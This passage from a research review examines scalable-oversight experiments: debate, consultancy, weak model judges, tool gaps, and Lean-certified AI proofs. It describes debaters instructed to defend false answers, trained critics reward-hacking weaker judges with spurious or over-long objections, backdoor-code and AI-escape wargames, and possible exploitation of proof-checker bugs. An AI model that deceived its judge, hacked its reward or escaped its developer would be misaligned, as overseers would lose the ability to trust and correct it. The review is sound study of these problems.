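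*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes a way to use such partial knowledge. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has five options, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. When an AI system answers wrongly, it has a one in four chance of picking the option the specialist ruled out. If it picks that option on 5% of questions, its error rate is about 20%, an estimate that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

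The method estimates how often a system is right across many questions, so a judge cannot use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer that the specialist has not ruled out. It also requires a list of options and someone who can reliably reject one of them. A cardiologist can reject one from a list of known diseases, but might be unable to reject any part of a new theory of how several diseases are connected.

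## Limiting tools: judges without search, code execution or proof checkers

A judge may have the training to assess an answer but lack the tools to test it, like a programmer who can read code but not run it. Researchers have studied tool gaps far less than the other kinds, and the main debate experiment designed around one withheld only a calculator.

### A calculator for the debaters only

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) used 100 school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which had to give an answer without writing out any working. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers also tested "propaganda", a protocol they meant as a simple model of RLHF,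 in which the judge reads one argument and cannot ask questions.

They measured how much better a system scores by being truthful than by being untruthful. For each question, they ran the protocol once with the system arguing for the correct answer and once with it arguing for a wrong one. The system's score depends on the probability that the judge gives to whichever answer it argued for. In its simplest form, the measure is:

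agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

p₁ is the judge's probability for the correct answer when the system argues for it, and p₂ is the judge's probability for the wrong answer when the system argues for that. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29, so the system does better by arguing for the correct answer. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because they come from separate runs.

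The researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms, which can produce infinite scores, for the published results. Their formula then reduces to 2 × (p₁ − p₂), which ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | p₁ − p₂, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |
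| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |

When both debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the system takes, so the measure is equivalent to the judge's score. The figures imply that the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of 81% alone and about 85% after such a debate, a small gain on a small set of questions. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, and the researchers suspect that asking questions exposed the judge to manipulation. The two protocols also used different prompts, so the questions may not fully explain the difference.

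The table gives one figure per protocol, so it does not show what difference the calculator made. The difference was probably slight, because a calculator cannot settle a dispute about what a sentence means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the wrong answers, was told to avoid arithmetic slips because the debaters would have calculators, and to prefer errors of understanding, such as reading "4 more than last time" as if last time had been 4 more. The judge's main handicap was probably that it was a weaker model, so the experiment is better evidence about a general capability gap than about a tool gap.

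### What the unaided judge never saw

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their measure partly because they object to using a judge's unaided accuracy as the baseline. A protocol gives the judge information as well as arguments. If a debater reports that 48 × 17 is 816, the judge receives a calculation that an unaided judge would have to do alone. If accuracy then rises, the cause could be either the calculation or the exchange of arguments.

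They also describe a protocol in which the system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of GSM8K questions, so this judge would be right just as often without supervising anything. The protocol scores zero on the new measure because the system would get the same reward for lying as for telling the truth.

The objection identifies a real problem of interpretation, but it is a weaker reason to abandon unaided accuracy. Someone deciding whether to adopt a protocol wants to know whether judges do better with it than without it, and supplying missing facts is a legitimate way to help judges. The new measure does not separate facts from argument either, because in a simultaneous debate it rises with the judge's score, whatever caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before the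 debate, which accounts for what the judge already knew but not for what the debaters supplied.

Experimenters could also give some judges the tool's output without any arguments. If judges who see a debate do better than this group, the difference would have to come from the arguments. Another group could use the tool itself, which would provide a ceiling for judges' performance. Tool gaps suit this design unusually well because a tool's output is easy to record and hand over.

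### Little evidence on search or code execution

Rahman and colleagues came closest to withholding a search engine. For each claim in their COVID-19 debates, they collected the top 15 Google results and had GPT-4o expand the snippets into longer passages. They also found misinformation for the debater with the false answer to cite, which often took targeted searches of unreliable sites. The judges saw only what the debaters chose to cite. However, the debaters worked from a prepared file and did not search during the debate, so the judges' disadvantage was an information gap. Because a model had expanded the passages, a citation was also less reliable than a verified quote from a story. No comparison group had search access, so the study can't show how much the lack of it hurt the judges.

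Other experiments remove the tools from everyone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's instructions state that nobody has code execution, search or a calculator. No published debate experiment appears to give a judge one of these tools in one condition and withhold it in another.

Studies of automated judges without debaters at least indicate how much the tools help. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) asked language models to pick the better of two responses, with and without web search and code execution. Guessing would score 50%.

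| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult programs, GPT-3.5 | 31% | 71% |
| Difficult programs, detailed judging instructions | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |

The programming gains are large partly because the judges without tools did worse than chance. GPT-4 wrote all the faulty programs, and the judges may have preferred its style. On the factual answers, better instructions helped almost as much as web search, and search added only two points for a judge that already had the better instructions. So an experimenter could easily mistake a badly instructed judge for one that needs a tool.

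On difficult mathematics problems, the tools improved on some judges but not on the best one. Training judges to use tools may change this. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared judges trained to use code execution with text-only judges trained on the same data. It reports that the judges with code execution were clearly better at mathematics and at checking whether a response followed instructions. Giving a judge a tool may therefore not close the gap if the judge uses it badly.

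### When only the debaters can run the tests

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a program checks passwords correctly. They can run the program, but the judge cannot. One debater reports that it lets in anyone who leaves the password blank.

If trusted software logs the test, the judge can read in the log that a blank password was accepted. The log gives the judge the one fact they lacked, much as a verified quote would, so the gap is one of information.

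Without a log, the judge could read the code. The program might compare the two passwords letter by letter and reject the attempt at the first mismatch. A blank password has no letters to compare, so the program never finds a mismatch. If the judge can follow this by hand, the gap is one of time, perhaps a minute for ten lines of code or years for ten million.

The program may have another flaw that can't be found by checking which passwords it accepts. Because it stops at the first wrong letter, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who measures the delays can work out the password one letter at a time. A judge without training in security could run the program many times and never think of timing it. Even if a debater logs the delays, the opponent may reply that ordinary network traffic would hide them, and the judge may not know who is right. Being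 able to run the code barely reduces this expertise gap.

Withholding a tool from a judge can make a debate experiment easier or harder than the supervision it is meant to represent. If the experimenter supplies trusted logs, debate may look better than it would on work where nobody can log the decisive facts. If there are no logs and the code is too long to trace, the judge has to choose between two assertions without checking either, which is harder than most real supervision. Researchers already build automated judges with tools, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that code execution and search were the most common tools in a sample of 34 such judges.

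Genuine test logs can still mislead a judge. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A debater defending it could honestly present all 1,000 results, and the judge would learn very little. The opponent needs only one failing input, which the judge can confirm with a single run. Tests are much better at showing that a program has a fault than that it has none, so a debater who correctly says that a program works has more difficulty proving it.

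### Proofs that people could not find

A proof checker can establish the general claim that tests cannot. Lean, the best known, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Mathematicians now use it on results they failed to find themselves, so this is a real capability gap that exists without an experimenter handicapping anyone.

One example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), an AI research system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

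In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Since he had both reasons, it is hard to tell how much the certificate alone would have convinced him.

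The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, is a clearer case. OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate in October 2026. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody seemed to have understood it, or the other proofs released with it, at that point. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the result for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". People could still be confident that the theorem was true because of the Lean certificate.

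The record so far supports that confidence. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. These cases show how much a judge can confirm when a trusted tool does the checking. They are not evidence that debate works, because no one had to weigh opposing arguments.

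### What a certificate leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a well-formed statement but reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

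An expert can spot the error about zero in two lines of code, but other statements are far longer. The AI-generated formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. Checking them takes time and expertise, so gaps in both remain, though they are smaller. Readers also have to notice what a certificate covers. Of 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

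*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the published argument. When an AI system translates an argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof doesn't show whether the published argument is sound. This matters to a supervisor who wants to reward good explanations as well as correct answers.

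The tool also has to be trustworthy and available. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks people to confirm that the whole project compiles, that the compilation includes the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson warns that "a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit" the remaining weaknesses, though he saw no sign of this happening. A judge may also lack the hardware to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the author of the Xena post to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic, whose work he was checking, lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

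A judge can have a correct certificate for the right statement and still not know what the result means. After the announcement of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, one computer scientist told a large social media following that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson explained that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. People can accept a theorem without understanding its proof, but deciding what to do with a result usually takes more understanding than confirming it.

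Many fields have no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can write a formal statement of what would make a foreign policy wise, or prove that a new drug will have no unexpected effects. For factual questions, the nearest substitute is search, but the judge still has to interpret the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an automated fact-checker made 62 errors on claims for which its database held the relevant evidence. For 56 of these errors, the model had been shown the complete evidence before it gave its verdict. The evidence in these tests was easy to find, so failed searches would probably cause a larger share of the errors on harder questions.

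## Weaker models judging stronger ones with nothing hidden

To create a general capability gap, researchers usually have a weaker language model judge a stronger one.

The practice began as a way to save time. Sandwiching with people is slow, because researchers have to devise a way for non-experts to use a model on a task that is too hard for them, and a participant can spend tens of minutes on a single question. In 2022, researchers planning such experiments began to ask whether a weaker model could take the non-expert's place, an arrangement known as artificial sandwiching. A study with people usually takes several weeks to set up, while researchers can test a new version of a protocol with a model in a few hours. They can also use more tasks, because a task only has to be too hard for the weaker model. But that model must still be good enough to make a serious attempt at the human's part.

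### When the judge's best strategy is to defer

Replacing the person with a model can remove the problem the experiment is meant to study. If the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by handing the task to the stronger one and accepting any answer it gives.

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and the judge would get 60 right alone. A judge that always defers to the assistant scores 80. A judge that overrules it on 20 questions does better only if the assistant was wrong on more than half of them, which is hard for a weaker model to achieve. But a judge that always defers doesn't supervise the assistant. If the assistant began to lie on 30 of the questions it had been answering correctly, the judge's score would fall to 50, and the judge would have no way of noticing.

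Experimenters therefore have to add a conflict of aims. Debate does this by instructing one side to defend a false answer, so the judge cannot trust both sides. In an early proposal, a weak chess program would try to learn from a strong one that sometimes deliberately recommended losing moves whose flaws only a good player would notice. In both cases the experimenter chooses the form of dishonesty, and a real system might be dishonest in a different way.

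Debate also does not show whether a weak supervisor can get a stronger system to understand what the supervisor wants, because the judge only chooses between answers that somebody else has written. Sandwiching was meant to test this as well.

### A result that would count against debate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the 2024 experiments in which models debated stories hidden from the judge effectively assume that the AI and the judge are equally smart and differ only in knowledge. He thought the future might look like that, but was far from certain. He suggested giving physics questions to a notably weaker judge and comparing its verdicts with the answers it could work out for itself. He thought such tests had lacked good results because GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge a debate, while GPT-4 was so close to the best debaters of the time that any benefit would be hard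 to measure.

Dan Valentine, who helped run the hidden-story debates, replied that the team had first spent a few weeks trying debates with nothing hidden, without success. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript mostly added noise on tasks GPT-4 already did well, and the debaters could not produce valid arguments on tasks it did badly.

Valentine then proposed a test of debate for when GPT-5 came out. GPT-4 would judge debates with nothing hidden from it, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 alone. If debate did not raise GPT-4 above its unaided accuracy, he would have less confidence in debate. Because the test requires a large difference between the models, a failure could not be explained by the judge having little room to improve. Unaided accuracy is also a stricter baseline than consultancy.

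### Programs and puzzles judged by weaker models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most detailed experiments of this kind. The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

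In their debates, unlike the usual kind, the debaters weren't assigned sides to defend. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed. Both then argued for their positions, and the judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer wrote and defended a solution without a critic.

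The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy, because judges in consultancy tend to approve whatever they see. The measure starts with a separate score for each possible verdict:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge approves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is 75.6% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 37.8%.

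The table lists the five pairings. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI, and the number in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's macro-F1, consultancy | Judge's macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 76.6% | 90.6% |
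| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | 74.1% | 73.9% |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings. It made no significant difference in the other two, though the study could have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points there. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and the researchers regard this as the safer estimate. In the three pairings where debate raised the score, plain accuracy was 8 to 11 points higher with debate than with consultancy.

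Most of the improvement came from judges catching more errors. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed. A developer who used the verdicts as a training signal would therefore reward fewer mistakes.

The size of the capability gap between judge and debaters does not explain which pairings benefited. The larger Qwen judge scored 8.5 points below its debaters when solving the problems and gained a great deal, while Qwen3-4B scored 13 points below and gained nothing.

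### A better critic and a judge that checks

Two conditions held in all three successful pairings and failed in both of the others. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that has seen only the problem and the solution. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by less than one point. Every debating model, including those in the unsuccessful pairings, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone did not predict a gain.

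The judge must also check the critic's claims. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, or that a proposed rule does not fit one of the grids, the judge needs to trace the program on that input or apply the rule to that grid. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which judges had reached the right verdict, and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it did so 78 to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead of testing it.

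The study had only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it cannot show whether either would be enough on its own. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conditions from that of general ability.

Checking may not have contributed much to accuracy even in the successful pairings. Judges that saw a critic scored within three points of the critic itself. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the debaters' own model, Qwen3.5-122B, raised the score in consultancy from 69% to 81% but left the score in debate at about 84%. If judges had been adding much scrutiny, a stronger judge should have done better in debate. The rates of checking are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only correct verdicts. When the critic was wrong, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Some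 of that drop must reflect harder questions, since those are the ones critics get wrong.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify solutions independently. Researchers had foreseen this difficulty in 2022. Nobody had told the critic to mislead, and it was the better classifier, so copying its opinion was close to the judge's best strategy. A commenter on their post said the design "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" (a marking system with extra steps) and argued that research on supervision should test debaters whose interests conflict. The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They had avoided forced dishonesty because it makes consultancy an artificially weak comparison.

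The exchange of arguments also made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening assessment reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases.

### How far this answers Valentine's challenge

The puzzle experiments meet several of Valentine's conditions. Nothing was hidden, the debaters were newer than GPT-5, and they solved 32 to 50 percentage points more of the puzzles than the judges did. But the judges were far stronger than GPT-4, and their task was easier than the one he had in mind. He wanted to know whether a debate helps a model answer questions it gets wrong alone. These judges only had to say whether a given solution was right, so the 12.5% of puzzles that Gemini 3 Flash could solve is the wrong baseline for measuring whether debate helped.

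The closest equivalent to unaided accuracy is the score of a judge that sees the problem and the solution but no arguments. Compared with that baseline, debate still raised scores by 19 points for Gemini, 15 for Claude and 17 for the larger Qwen pairing. These are the strongest positive results yet for debate in which nothing is hidden from the judge.

The choice of baseline matters more in the mathematics experiments that the team added in June 2026. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0% with no arguments, 74.6% after debate and 68.2% after consultancy. Debate's six-point lead over consultancy came from consultancy making the judge less accurate, since debate left its accuracy almost unchanged.

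Judges nearer to GPT-4's level have done less well. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) called hidden information "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry" and tested weaker judges from whom nothing was hidden. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, and the advisers were two pairs of much stronger models: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They used difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right.

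| Condition | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Advisers work together to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 30 points, which passes Valentine's test taken literally, but the whole gain could have come from cutting the options to two, one of which was always correct. A judge who ignored every argument and tossed a coin between those two answers would score 50%. The debates themselves appear to have added nothing, and judges did better reading two separate cases than reading a debate.

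In the protocol that did best, the advisers look for the claim at the root of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the answer that the advisers agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, so the protocol hardly uses it. Always trusting the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the protocol achieved. Deferring to the advisers makes sense if they are generally honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. But a judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer would offer little protection against advisers that agreed on a false one.

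Carro and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and this pairing is probably the closest match to the models Valentine had in mind. But they report that the ability gap was smallest for proprietary judges such as GPT-4o, so the test probably lacked the large gap Valentine required.

None of these experiments meets all of his conditions, but together they suggest that the result he feared may depend on the judge. The strongest judges of early 2026 gained from a critic, while judges about as capable as GPT-4o mini did not clearly gain from debate. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, because newer models have made it possible to find a judge that can follow a debate and is still well behind the debaters. The successes therefore provide little evidence about judges who cannot follow the arguments.

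### Widening the gap

An experimenter can swap models to see how a protocol's success changes with the size of the capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, testing a range of models in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it.

The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is d points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

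1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, 24% against one rated 200 points higher, and 9% against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. On that scale, a 400-point lead means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

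They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each have an 80% chance of success will both succeed only 64% of the time. Adding stages makes each one easier but also adds more chances to fail. The table gives the estimated success rates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages for each game.

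| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify the one secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a program with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. At this gap, listening to the debate adds an estimated less than two percentage points to the judge's accuracy. The estimated success rates generally fall further as the gap grows, and the rate for debate levels off at about 50%.

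A widening capability gap does not affect every game in the same way, so a single average for oversight would hide the differences. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. In the code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor. Once they had one, they were no better at hiding it.

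These percentages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to the models' ratings and assume that the trends continue. Users' votes are also an imperfect measure of ability. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and in the wargame another model decided whether the AI had escaped. Some of the debates also had an information gap, because judges could not read the article that a question was based on. The exact figures are less believable than the general finding that a protocol that works across a small gap may fail across a large one.

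### Debaters trained against a weaker judge

Training creates a conflict of aims even when no one tells the model to lie. A model rewarded for convincing a judge can earn that reward by being right or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Researchers call the latter reward hacking.

In two 2026 studies, researchers trained models to debate solutions to mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge, with partly conflicting results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues found that the model proposing solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

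*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* itself, from Google DeepMind, reports a better outcome. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the gap opened during the experiment. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

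(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The baseline here is a model trained without debate, so this figure is not the share of the gap that a protocol closes for a judge.

The success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more and more, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain itself. The researchers think that debate training will probably lead to hacking of the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. Weakening the judge further made the hacking start sooner, although an extra round of debate could compensate.

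The two studies also created their gaps differently. The DeepMind researchers say the model Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the team weakened it by limiting how much it could reason. The model in the DeepMind study still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions, which is closer to training a system on work at the edge of its ability. But the tasks and models also differed, so the difference in gaps may not explain the difference in results.

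### The case for this kind of gap

A general capability gap resembles the gap between people and superhuman AI more closely than the others do in one important way, because a weaker model is usually behind in knowledge, reasoning and attention at once. It can see the whole problem and still fail to understand why an objection is decisive. The hidden-story experiments hardly tested this kind of failure. Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap directly in 2024 and also found debate less helpful when nothing was hidden.

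Researchers can also adjust the size of the gap. Testing a series of pairings can at least reveal a trend, as in the four games, whereas a single result, such as a 14-point gain for one pair of models, cannot show what would happen with a much stronger debater. Repeating the test with people would be much slower.

The DeepMind researchers consider it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next during training. If they use debate this way, the judge will be a weaker model rather than a person, so an experiment with a weaker model as judge reproduces that arrangement on a smaller scale. People would still need a reason to trust the first judge in the chain, and a debate between later models cannot provide one.

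### The case against

The resemblance is weaker when the judge is supposed to represent a person. Elasky and colleagues always used a judge and debaters from the same developer, so the models may have had similar training data and habits. A commenter on their post pointed out that the judge might therefore find the debaters' arguments easier to follow than a person would, but might also overlook the same errors they do.

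Suppose a proposer gives 100 wrong answers. The critic would miss 20 of the errors, and the judge, working alone, would miss 40. If their blind spots were unrelated, and the judge rejected any answer in which either had noticed a mistake, only about 8 errors would get through:

100 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 8

If the judge missed everything the critic missed, 20 would get through. A human judge might be closer to the first case than to the second, even if they solved fewer of the problems than the model did. The researchers thought shared blind spots were the more likely of the commenter's two effects. Testing for them would require a judge from another developer with a similar solving rate, and the same debaters.

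Weak models also fail in ways that people usually do not. They may know many facts and still make mistakes in simple arithmetic, as some judges did when they tried to check a critic's claims. They may prefer an argument because it is longer. Valentine expected that debaters who knew their judge was a model would try strange adversarial tactics, and he thought models were far more vulnerable to these than people are. If he is right, training debaters against a model could reveal flaws that human judges do not have, while missing the sympathies and prior beliefs that a system could exploit in people.

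The evidence on whether model judges can predict human ones is mixed. When Valentine's team gave GPT-4 the transcripts of earlier debates between people, its verdicts matched the human judges' much more often for debates than for consultancies. This gives some support to using models to compare versions of debate. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading debates, while most of the weaker models did not benefit comparably from the same debates.

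This gap differs from the one between people and superhuman AI partly in which abilities the judge lacks. Gemini 3 Flash is roughly the same kind of system as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less able. A person may know far less and read far more slowly than either model, yet notice something that both miss. Using an even weaker model as the judge would widen the gap without making the judge any more like a person.

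## How each kind of gap can make a protocol look better or worse than it is

The table applies the five questions from the first section to each gap. Its last two rows give the main reason a typical experiment might make a protocol look better or worse than it would be against superhuman AI.

| | Information gap | Time gap | Tool gap | Expertise gap | General capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
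| Can the judge follow the reasons once shown them? | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often not | Depends on the judge |
| Can the judge check the decisive claims? | Yes, with verified quotes | Yes, by looking in the text | Yes, if trusted software logs the results | Partly, because the evidence needs interpreting | Only by working through the problem |
| Does the judge know what is missing? | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often not | Often not |
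| How many abilities does the gap span? | None: only a text is missing | None: only time is missing | One or two, such as calculating | Mainly knowledge and the skill to use it | Most of them |
| Would more time alone close it? | No, while the text stays hidden | Yes | Sometimes | Only years of training | Probably not |
| Main upward bias | A short quote often settles the question | The judge already has every concept needed | A log can turn a hard dispute into a plain fact | Debaters can reuse explanations that people have written | The judge is the same kind of system as the debaters |
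| Main downward bias | The judge cannot find what the debaters overlook | Reading the arguments leaves less time for the source | Without a log, the judge hears only two assertions | Real supervisors would often know more than lay judges | Model judges may be too weak or unpractised to use a good argument |

The upward bias in the last column is the hardest to measure, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists it among the limitations of its experiments.

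Most of the other upward biases come from the questions, so experimenters usually have to find different questions to reduce them. The downward biases come mainly from the participants and the rules, and experimenters can often reduce them by training the judges or changing the procedure.

### The mix of questions

Suppose a protocol's accuracy depends on what a question requires. Judges are right 80% of the time when a checkable fact settles the question, 60% when they must draw an inference, and 50%, no better than guessing, when they lack a concept the answer depends on. These numbers are invented. In a test with 90% factual questions, 10% inference questions and no missing concepts, the protocol scores:

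(0.90 × 80) + (0.10 × 60) = 78%

If future supervision involves 20% factual questions, 40% inference questions and 40% missing concepts, the same protocol scores:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.40 × 60) + (0.40 × 50) = 60%

The test overstates the protocol's future accuracy by 18 points, even though every verdict was scored correctly and the protocol's accuracy on each kind of question is the same in both settings. With other mixes of questions, the test overstates accuracy by less or understates it.

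| Test mix (fact / inference / missing concept) | Test score | Compared with the future 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 78% | 18 points too high |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 68% | 8 points too high |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 60% | The same |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 56% | 4 points too low |
| 0 / 20 / 80 | 52% | 8 points too low |

With these accuracies, each factual question raises the score above the 50% expected from guessing by three times as much as each inference question does. Three times the share of factual questions plus the share of inference questions equals 1 for the future mix here, and the bias reverses when a test's sum falls below that. The third row's sum is also exactly 1, though its mix is very different from the future one, so a test can give the right total with the wrong mix of questions.

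The future mix is uncertain too. If people mostly supervise work that a proof checker or reliable tests can verify, the mix might be 95/5/0. The protocol would then score 79%, and the first test's score would be slightly too low.

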